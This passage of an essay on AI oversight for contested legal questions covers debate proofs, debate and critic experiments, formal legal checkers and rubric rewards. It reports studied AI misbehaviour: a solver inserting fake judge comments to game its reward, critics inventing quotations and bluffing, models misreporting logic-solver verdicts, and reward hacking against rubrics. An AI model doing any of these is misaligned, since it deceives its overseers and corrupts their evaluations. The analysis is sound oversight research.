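The proofs also assume that each question has a right answer, the point on which Hart and Dworkin disagreed. In a debate about a yes-or-no question, exactly one answer is correct by definition. The theorem about K-Lipschitz computations covers only questions for which following the instructions gives a yes more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. If the instructions are to ask one rater about Sunday contracts, and raters split evenly, the theorem doesn't cover the question. *Human-LLM Deliberation*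 explicitly leaves out statements with no definite truth value.

The proofs also assume that everyone accepts the rule that turns the answers about subclaims into a conclusion, and that correct answers always produce a correct conclusion. The second assumption fails if the list of subclaims leaves out the committee report, even if every answer on the list is right. Lawyers also disagree about the rule. In the snail darter case, Burger and Powell disagreed about what evidence of Congress's intention a court needed before accepting an absurd result.

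### Ten considerations

Suppose a court judge weighs ten considerations in a case between Tom and Tim. Each gets a score from −1 (strongly for Tim) to 1 (strongly for Tom), and Tom wins if the total is above zero. Each score may be off by up to 0.05, so the total may be off by up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

| Total | Range after possible errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Tom wins whatever the errors |
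| 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Either side could win |

The number of considerations, like K in the Lipschitz condition, limits how far small errors can move the result.

The second row assumes that the errors add up, which they may not. If they are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the total will typically be off by only about 0.09, and Tom's margin of 0.3 is fairly safe. But the margin disappears if the court judge favours Tom by 0.03 on every consideration, and asking the same sort of person again won't reduce that bias.

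An error of 0.05 is also optimistic for legal judgments. A lawyer who reads *Ashdown* broadly might score it 0.8, while one who reads it narrowly might score it 0.1. If every score could be off by 0.2, the total could be off by 2, and even the first row would no longer be safe. Legal considerations also affect one another. The committee report lowers the preamble's score by much more than 0.05, to roughly zero.

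### Are hard cases the unstable ones?

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small when reasoning draws on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and they give legal arguments as an example. Whether ρ is small depends on how the pieces fit together. The proofs use yes-or-no answers, so suppose that each consideration either favours Tom or doesn't.

| How the argument for Tom works | ρ |
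|---|---|
| Any one of three points is enough, and all three are true | 1 |
| Everything depends on one point | 1 |
| Tom needs six of ten points and has nine | 2.25 |
| Tom needs all of three points and has them | 3 |
| Tom needs six of ten points and has six | 6 |

Close cases are less stable. The difference between 2.25 and 6 is manageable at one level, where a person could check all ten points. Over three levels, it becomes the difference between about 11 and 216, and it keeps growing as levels are added. Legal tests with many required elements have the same problem, because a claimant has to prove every element.

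The second row is less obvious. Many hard cases depend on one contested question, such as whether sacrilege depends on what people promise or on when they promise it. An argument like that is stable by this definition, since the second system can identify the point to examine. But that point is as hard as the original question, and if the systems can't divide it further, the raters have to judge it. So some hard cases easily meet the stability condition but depend entirely on the raters' judgment, which the proofs assume is correct.

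A defender of debate can reply that the prover needs only one stable way of dividing the question, and that training would reward it for finding one. Tom's side could replace a fragile chain of analogies with three separate arguments, from *Ashdown*, from the rules on Sunday trading and from freedom of contract. If each is enough on its own, ρ falls to 1. This is a good reply when the instability comes from a poor choice of argument. But some of the dispute then moves to whether each argument is enough on its own, because Tim's side will deny that freedom of contract is. And if the reasons are as close as 0.3, grouping them differently won't widen the margin.

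When neither side can find a stable argument, prover-estimator debate rejects whichever answer the prover gives. That is safe, but it gives the prover little reward for being right about a close case. Irving and colleagues had suggested that judges should reward a system for admitting ignorance if it can successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. The ten considerations show why this might work. With a total of 0.3 and a possible error of 0.5, nobody can safely say that Tom wins. The claim that neither side leads by more than 1 is safe, because the true total must be between −0.2 and 0.8. A debate about whether the case is close could therefore be stable even when a debate about who should win is not.

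## What experiments with debate and critics found

The proofs apply to debaters who play perfectly before a judge who answers the smallest question correctly. The experiments use real models and judges who often get that question wrong.

In two early studies that favoured debate, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, partly because a lone consultant could obscure the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the same advantage with language models as debaters. But the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters were partly just finding passages for the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested tasks in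 which nothing was hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on these tasks.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model wrote solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution. Debate added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model, which decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view.

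They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can look accurate if most solutions are right. Each class of solution, correct and incorrect, gets its own score:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly put in that class, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct:

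| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct | F1, incorrect | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Rejects 15 of the 30 wrong solutions and 5 of the 70 right ones | 80% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The second judge is 10 points more accurate, but its macro-F1 is 32 points higher. An improvement can therefore sound larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

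| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
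| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy worked better with that prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, where wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections.

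Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Those pairings also had some of the least capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

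### One objection checked, another dismissed

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two of the transcripts. In the first, the task was to arrange *n* points in a tree, a branching diagram with a single root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number *s*. A subtree is a point together with everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from attaching all the other points directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has *n* points and each of the others has one. The program should have treated any total below 2*n* − 1 as impossible, but it did so only for totals below *n*.

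Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases, made a table of checks and approved the program. With a critic, the judge learned the correct minimum and saw a case the program would get wrong, in which three points were supposed to give a total of three. The judge worked out for itself that the minimum for three points is five, traced what the program would do and rejected it.

In the second transcript, the critic correctly pointed out that the program worked for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed when *n* was 0. The judge produced another table of checks, in which the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that did not exist in the code, and confidently dismissed the objection. The equivalent mistake in the Sunday case would be to answer the objection about *Corrow* by writing that the court had considered Good Friday, without opening the judgment.

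A judge's table of checks is therefore weak evidence that it checked anything relevant. An overseer would need to see whether the judge went back to the code or the judgment and looked at the disputed point.

A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the design was more like "a scaffolded grader" than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic was free to agree with the solution and had not been trained to win. That may be why one critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict with rebuttals as without them 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals may matter more when a critic has a reason to bluff.

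### Training critics to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model on competition-style mathematics problems in two roles, as a solver who wrote solutions and as a critic who attacked them. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. Here, a smaller model judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the verdicts. If six of the eight favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

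For comparison, a solver was also trained without a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it stayed close to its peak as training continued. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The two-point gain from the critic is small, but the stability is valuable because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

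The critics exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, their critiques grew longer and soon won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training results in hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also prevents critics from explaining subtle errors. A critic can say in fewer than 50 words that nobody in *Corrow* raised the day of signing, but might need several pages to explain why *Ashdown* should be read narrowly.

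Telling the critic to be honest did not help for long. When it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved the same way as a critic told to argue against every solution.

Weakening the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words made the bluffing worse. Critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Rebuttals therefore helped in this setting, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic.

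In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As in the transcript about *n* = 0, having the right objection was not enough to convince the judge.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* studies the same pressure without the expense of training a model. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and selected the ones the judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique largely fixed this. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no detectable difference, but with only 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Adding a round of rebuttals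 improved accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

Some evidence also suggests that training debaters to win can help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the judges could see the underlying story only through passages the debaters quoted.

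### Wrong advisers who persuade

Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing to hurried readers. But a model can be persuasive when wrong even without such training. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In consultancy, the researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue that a claim was true or that it was false.

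| Judge's first answer | Side the consultant argued | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When a consultant argued against a judge's answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time if it was correct and about three-quarters of the time if it was wrong. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they were right, but not by enough to make consultancy useful, as overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

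Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two copies of GPT-4o debated. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference for sceptics was small enough to be due to chance.

Consultancy looks particularly bad in experiments like this because the consultant is wrong half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, mentions an early AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that judge believed right and wrong consultants equally often, it would be right only half the time, however good the arguments were. In ordinary use, advisers are usually right more than half the time, so trusting them is harder to beat.

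In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic situation with questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model had answered about three in four questions correctly when asked directly.

In the first study, 192 people questioned the model before choosing between two answers. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. That last comparison was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

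In the second study, 106 people read the model's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a model-written list of points to check. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. An overseer therefore can't assume that someone who has researched an answer for 20 minutes has tested it.

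Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On general knowledge questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Many may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This works as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it isn't a way to evaluate the model's arguments.

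### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared human and AI judges on questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted supersonic flights or only supported research into them.

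The human experiments had 507 participants in total. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a consultant. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may reflect an unlucky start. About a quarter of the people who read a debate reported at least 85% confidence afterward. They were right more often than the less confident people, but their accuracy was 75%, which suggests that they were still overconfident.

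The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it, several other models barely changed, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that most AI judges had already learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate added little information and could lower their confidence in those facts. GPT-5.2 was much more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate.

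Combining the verdicts of several people helped. Majority votes went from 43.1% accuracy before the debate to 62.5% after it, and letting people discuss the question afterwards added nothing. Discussion was riskier among copies of a single AI model. In panels of seven, copies in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while copies in a wrong minority switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. These panels also had more varied instructions, so using different models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result fits Goldman's point that the independence of experts matters more than their number.

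### When the advisers agree

If a weak judge has trouble choosing between opposing experts, the experts could try to settle the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. In each round, the models identified the main source of their disagreement, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model made the final decision.

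| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The improvement over debate is large, but the judge contributed very little to it. For one judge examined more closely, the consultants reached agreement in 607 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of them. The method mainly measured how often two models could persuade each other of the right answer. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair was right about 64.6% of the time on average, so following it would have worked slightly better, though an overseer might not know which model that was.

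Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and call it an *agreement trap* when both settle on a wrong answer. Agreement creates a further problem in law, because if two systems start on opposite sides of the Sunday question and then agree that the contract is valid, the judge may no longer realise that competent lawyers disagree. An overseer using this method should at least keep a record of the original disagreement and the reason each system gave for changing its answer.

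### What an answer key leaves out

All these experiments score judges against an answer key, such as tests for a program, the solution to a puzzle or the answers to multiple-choice questions. The COVID claims were controversial among the public, but they too had a key, because experts had labelled them true or false by comparing them with scientific articles. Tom's question is different because experts disagree about the answer.

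Good answer keys are hard to find even for code and mathematics. A version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that also covers mathematics reports abandoning several collections of problems because their answer keys were too often wrong.

An answer key also usually covers the conclusion rather than the argument. When Elasky and colleagues tried debate on mathematics problems, models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong. A legal memo can likewise rest on a misreading of a case and still reach the right conclusion.

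If the question is open, even the conclusion can't be scored. Suppose 40% of judges think the contract is valid before a debate and 58% think so afterwards. An experimenter would need an answer key to call this an improvement or a failure. The shift alone shows only that some judges changed their minds, much as the contracts professors' choices showed which answers they preferred, not which were legally correct.

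At least one debate experiment, cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, has used subjective questions. The cited paper's title gives its main finding, that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs. If this holds for law, a debate between two copies of a model that leans towards Tom would favour Tom, and the judge might mistake the model's leaning for the strength of Tom's case.

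### What should carry over to contested questions

The findings about the judge's weaknesses are the most likely to carry over. A judge that favours long critiques or accepts invented quotations will probably do so in legal disputes too, because neither weakness depends on the question having a known answer. The problem may well be worse there, since a judge has fewer ways to discover that a persuasive legal argument was wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder to detect in subjective fields than in mathematics.

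The benefit of checking an objection should carry over to objections about things people can look up, such as whether anyone in *Corrow* mentioned Good Friday. But in the programming examples, one failing case was enough to show that a program was wrong, whereas a legal objection can be true without refuting the conclusion. So there is no good reason to expect a gain of 14 points on a question like Tom's.

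For the same reason, it would be risky to rely on the finding that one critique works as well as a longer exchange. Further replies add little once a judge has confirmed that a program fails, but in the dispute over the preamble, each new reply could reverse the result.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that anyone planning to use debate first check, on a small set of answers with known labels, whether the critic recognises mistakes better than the judge. This is sensible advice, but nobody can supply those labels for sentence 5. Testing the critic on settled legal questions would help only if critics who recognise mistakes there also recognise them in contested arguments, and none of these experiments tested whether they do.

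### Planting flaws in arguments on open questions

Experimenters could avoid some of this by planting known flaws in arguments about questions that have no agreed answer. A panel of lawyers would first choose 50 questions on which most of them thought a court could lawfully rule either way, whichever side they favoured themselves. Other lawyers would write the best memo they could for each side of each question. The experimenters would then make a second version of every memo with one planted flaw, giving 200 memos, half of them flawed. No judge would see both versions of the same memo.

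The flaws should range from ones that a judge can simply look up to ones that require legal judgment:

| Planted flaw | Example in the Sunday case | How a judge could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | The memo changes the words of *Ashdown* | Search the judgment |
| Missing source | The memo relies on the preamble and leaves out the later committee report | Compare the two documents and their dates |
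| Shifted meaning | "The thing promised" means the goods in one sentence and the purpose of the contract in another | Compare how the memo uses the words |
| Overstated case | The memo says that *Corrow* decided that holy days never matter | Read the judgment and decide how far it goes |

Judges with no legal training would assess some memos alone, some with a consultant defending them, some with a single critique and some with a critique and a reply. They would say whether each memo contained a serious flaw and, if so, identify it. The experimenters could score the judges by macro-F1 because whether a memo contains a planted flaw has an answer, even though the legal question doesn't. A judge who called all 200 memos flawed would catch every planted flaw but score only 0.33.

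If critics helped with altered quotations and missing sources but not with overstated cases, that would suggest debate mainly improves the parts of legal work that can be looked up. A clear gain in the last row would be the first good evidence that the programming results extend to argued claims. The experimenters should repeat the test with critics trained to win, since critics that only try to be helpful may not bluff.

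Among the memos without planted flaws, judges should approve those for Tom about as often as those for Tim, and a debate shouldn't make them much more certain that only one ruling is lawful. If it does, the method is creating confidence that the panel of lawyers doesn't share.

Some of the memos that the experimenters left unaltered will contain natural flaws that their writers missed, so an objection that looks like a false alarm may be correct. Lawyers who don't know which memos were altered should therefore review every objection to the unaltered ones. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, as with the bugs that contractors inserted for OpenAI's code critic. A judge who found every flaw in the memos might still be unable to say which of two sound memos gives the stronger reasons.

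## Certifying the form of an argument and marking its open points

Some proposals guarantee only part of an argued answer, such as its arithmetic or the completeness of its steps, and leave the rest to a person. They don't require a judge to decide which of two sound memos gives the stronger reasons.

The most ambitious is a design that Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, adapt from mathematics, where a language model proposes steps of a proof and a simple program checks them. Their legal version has three stages:

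1. A language model translates the relevant law into a program in a formal language.
2. A small checker, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects the program. If it rejects the program, the model gets an error report and tries again.
3. A language model explains the result in ordinary prose.

The kernel contains no language model. It checks that each operation applies to the right kind of object, so a case about remedies can't support a claim about jurisdiction. It also checks constraints such as "the tax owed is never negative" by searching for an input that would break them. If no such input exists, the constraint always holds.

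### Values, conflicts and gaps

The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for law. As *CUTECat* (2024) explains, laws often consist of a base case and exceptions scattered through the text. Catala expresses this structure as a default rule:

(e₁, …, eₙ | j := c)

Here j is the condition for the general rule, c is the rule's result, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it returns a *conflict*. If none applies, it returns c when j is true and an *empty* result when j is false. Heydari and Leowald interpret a value as a determinate legal conclusion, a conflict as an ambiguity that needs argument, and an empty result as a gap in the law.

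Suppose a second statute validates every contract signed at a licensed fair. A program might then contain the general rule that a contract is valid if both parties signed it, with the sacrilege statute and the fair statute as exceptions.

| Contract | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a cart, signed on a Wednesday | General rule | Valid |
| For mock-mass vessels | Sacrilege exception | Invalid |
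| For mock-mass vessels, signed at a licensed fair | Both exceptions | Conflict |
| For a cart, but Tim never signed | Nothing | Empty |

The third row is useful because a fluent memo could easily have applied one statute and ignored the other. But a conflict or an empty result may come from the program rather than the law. If lawyers agree that the later statute prevails, the programmer only has to add that priority. The last row isn't a real gap either, since any lawyer would say there is no contract.

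More importantly, the original Sunday contract produces neither a conflict nor an empty result. Someone enters yes or no for whether the contract is sacrilegious, and the kernel accepts the answer that follows. A conflict appears only when two encoded rules clash, but Tom and Tim disagree about one word in one rule.

### Deadlines and tax forms

Heydari and Leowald promise a provably correct result for rule-bound calculations. For questions that are open-textured in Hart's sense, meaning they fall at the edge of a rule, they promise only that the argument includes every required step and that the steps are validly linked.

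Their example of a calculation is a deadline under the German Civil Code. Suppose someone has one month to respond to a letter that arrives on Friday 29 January 2027:

1. The day of arrival doesn't count, so the period begins on 30 January.
2. The month would end on 29 February, but 2027 has no such date.
3. The period therefore ends on the last day of the month, 28 February.
4. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday 1 March.

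Nobody has to weigh reasons at any step. The kernel can also verify, for every possible date, that the deadline does not fall before the triggering event or the unadjusted end of the period.

However, "correct" here means only that the result follows from the rules in the program. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a program may encode the wrong rule, and their own summary of the Code, in which the period ends on the day corresponding to the one before the trigger, shows how easily this could happen. If the trigger is an event, such as the arrival of a letter, this is a day too early, because the Code uses the day with the same number as the event. For a letter received on 10 May, a program that followed their wording would set the deadline at 9 June instead of 10 June and still pass both checks. They also want to test programs against worked examples from legal commentaries, because these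 would expose such a mistake.

Formalising real law can work well. *Catala* (2021) reports a program for the whole French family-benefits calculation in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Writing out the law formally also exposed an error in existing software, though accounts differ on where the error was. Heydari and Leowald write that Catala helped find a bug in the official benefits software. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a comparison in which Catala matched the official simulator, and OpenFisca, a separate model of the benefits system, was missing a rule.

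More recently, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate US tax forms into code. They ran the code on sample returns and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong figure. They tested GPT-6 on returns that accountants had written separately and that the model had not seen during repair. It got 66% right when it worked from the instructions with web search, and 100% when it wrote and repaired code first.

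Even a perfect score left some of the code untested, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of its branches. Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different answers. Six of the seven differences were the model's mistakes, but the other came from an error in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. Tax forms are also an unusually favourable case, because they already set out the law as instructions for ordinary taxpayers.

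### Five questions about the Commerce Clause

The weaker guarantee is the one that matters for Tom's memo. Heydari and Leowald illustrate it with the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between states. Their program asks five questions drawn from *United States v. Lopez* (1995):

- Is the activity economic?
- Does the statute require a link to movement between states?
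- Did Congress make findings about the effect on commerce?
- Is the causal link to commerce too remote?
- Does the law intrude on matters traditionally left to the states?

The language model marks each factor as supporting the regulation, opposing it or neutral, and must give a reason. The kernel checks that the model has addressed every factor, consistently and in the right order.

This would catch some bad arguments. For example, if a program for sacrilege cases had a required field for what the parties promised, Tom's memo would have failed for leaving it out. But the kernel doesn't evaluate the reasons. In *Lopez*, the Supreme Court split five to four over a federal ban on guns near schools. The government argued that guns cause crime and damage education, which harms the economy. The kernel could pass a program that treats this chain of causes as too remote, and also one that treats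 it as close enough. It could even pass a program whose only reason for classifying gun possession as economic is that guns cost money.

The kernel may also reject a respectable argument. Heydari and Leowald encode the rule that if an activity isn't economic, the regulation fails regardless of the other factors. Yet in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court said that it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. A lawyer could rely on that statement, but the kernel would treat the argument as an error of form because whoever wrote the program had already settled a disputed point of law.

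### Finding the missing premise

Translating an argument into logic can at least show which premises its author left out. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled examples from confidentiality agreements according to whether a clause strictly implied or contradicted a given statement. In 89 examples where earlier annotators had found an implication or a contradiction, they found neither. One clause covered information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". A lawyer would naturally take this to include spoken information, but a logic program needs the extra premise that speech is a form of disclosure.

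Language models often supplied such premises without any basis in the contract. The models also reported verdicts as though a logic solver had produced them, when the solver gave a different answer on the same formulas. All five models did this, in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases. An overseer therefore has to run the solver rather than rely on a model's account of what it would return.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find a minimal set of extra assumptions that would decide the question, and then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For Tom's memo, the assumption might be that only what the parties promise can make a contract sacrilegious. This use of formal checking is promising because it directs the lawyer straight to sentence 5. But a minimal set can consist of one very broad assumption, which the lawyer might approve just because it sounds reasonable.

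### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

Heydari and Leowald expect formal checking to cover more of the law over time. They rely on the philosopher John Horty's model of precedent. In this model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason for its ruling above the competing reason, and later courts must respect that ranking.

Suppose a court has held that a moped is a "vehicle" under a park ban. It ruled that the danger from a fast, motor-powered machine outweighs the moped's recreational use.

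| New case | Reasons present | What the next court may do |
|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | The same danger, and recreation | It must call the scooter a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | Recreation only | It must not call the tricycle a vehicle |
| Ambulance | Emergency use, which no court has weighed | It may decide either way |

Whatever the court decides about the ambulance adds to the ranking. Heydari and Leowald argue that as rulings accumulate, fewer cases will be like the ambulance, and the kernel will be able to check more cases.

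This is plausible as long as the list of reasons stays the same. Suppose there are three possible reasons for calling something a vehicle and three against. There are then 49 ways to set one or more reasons on one side against one or more on the other. A fourth reason on one side raises the number to 105. Because an extra reason can't weaken its own side, earlier rulings settle some of the 56 new combinations, but they leave others open. Delivery robots, for example, might bring in reasons that no court considered when ruling on mopeds. Precedent can therefore settle familiar cases while new inventions keep producing unfamiliar ones, and Heydari and Leowald don't measure which happens faster.

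The ranking also depends on how someone describes the reasons. If *Corrow* ranked freedom of contract above "signed on a holy day", a court must enforce Tom's contract too. But if the losing reason was "signed on Good Friday", the ranking doesn't cover Sundays. Choosing between these descriptions means deciding whether sentence 6 is right, so the lawyer can't use the formal model to make the choice.

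Courts can also reverse a settled ranking. Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute over whether a dredge was a "vessel". A federal appeals court thought precedent had settled the question, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that the dredge was a vessel. A kernel that relied on the earlier precedent would have certified the answer the Supreme Court rejected.

### Training on the kernel's verdict

Heydari and Leowald would also use the kernel to train the model that writes the programs. The model writes several programs for the same legal text. Each gets full credit if it passes the kernel's basic checks and a set of tests, partial credit if it passes only the basic checks, and no credit otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write the programs that score above their group's average. Legal experts correct difficult failures, and their corrections become new training material.

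Heydari and Leowald call this reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because the model can earn it only with an output that the kernel can certify. That is an advantage over a judge who can be flattered, at least for calculations with good tests. But for the Commerce Clause, the kernel accepts any permitted answer to "Is the activity economic?" Training a model only on the kernel's verdict would not reward it for answering that question well, and it might learn to give whichever answer makes the rest of the program easiest to complete. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with existing legal AI.

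### Scoring arguments with rubrics

Rubrics can cover more than the kernel because they can include criteria for whether a reason is good. *PRBench* (2025) provides a large public collection of expert-written criteria for legal and financial reasoning. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts wrote criteria for the facts and issues of each question, and three experts annotated each one independently. The experts earned about $44 to $74 per question for writing a reference answer and its criteria.

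In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Chinese legal models. They scored an answer's style, its legal elements (parties, facts, statutes and decision) and its chain of reasoning. Training on preferences derived from these scores improved all three. But the style score measures how closely an answer's vocabulary, connectives and sentence lengths resemble those of real judgments, so a bad argument can score well by sounding judicial. For some tasks, a rule-based program scores the chain by comparing its steps with a prescribed sequence, so a step of the right type in the right place can match even if it rests on a misreading of a case.

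Rubrics may also fail to distinguish good legal work from adequate work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or compared two answers and chose the better one. The rubric scores favoured the higher-quality answer 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Direct comparison did so 67% of the time and took less than half as long. Answers of different quality tied on individual criteria in about three-quarters of comparisons.

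Direct comparison also has a weakness, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers ran a follow-up in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers. This isn't necessarily bias, since good legal analysis often needs more words, but an overseer couldn't safely train a model on these preferences without controlling for length.

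Training against a rubric can make answers worse overall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this in medicine and science (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In one medical experiment, strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on verifying a claim or avoiding something undesirable.

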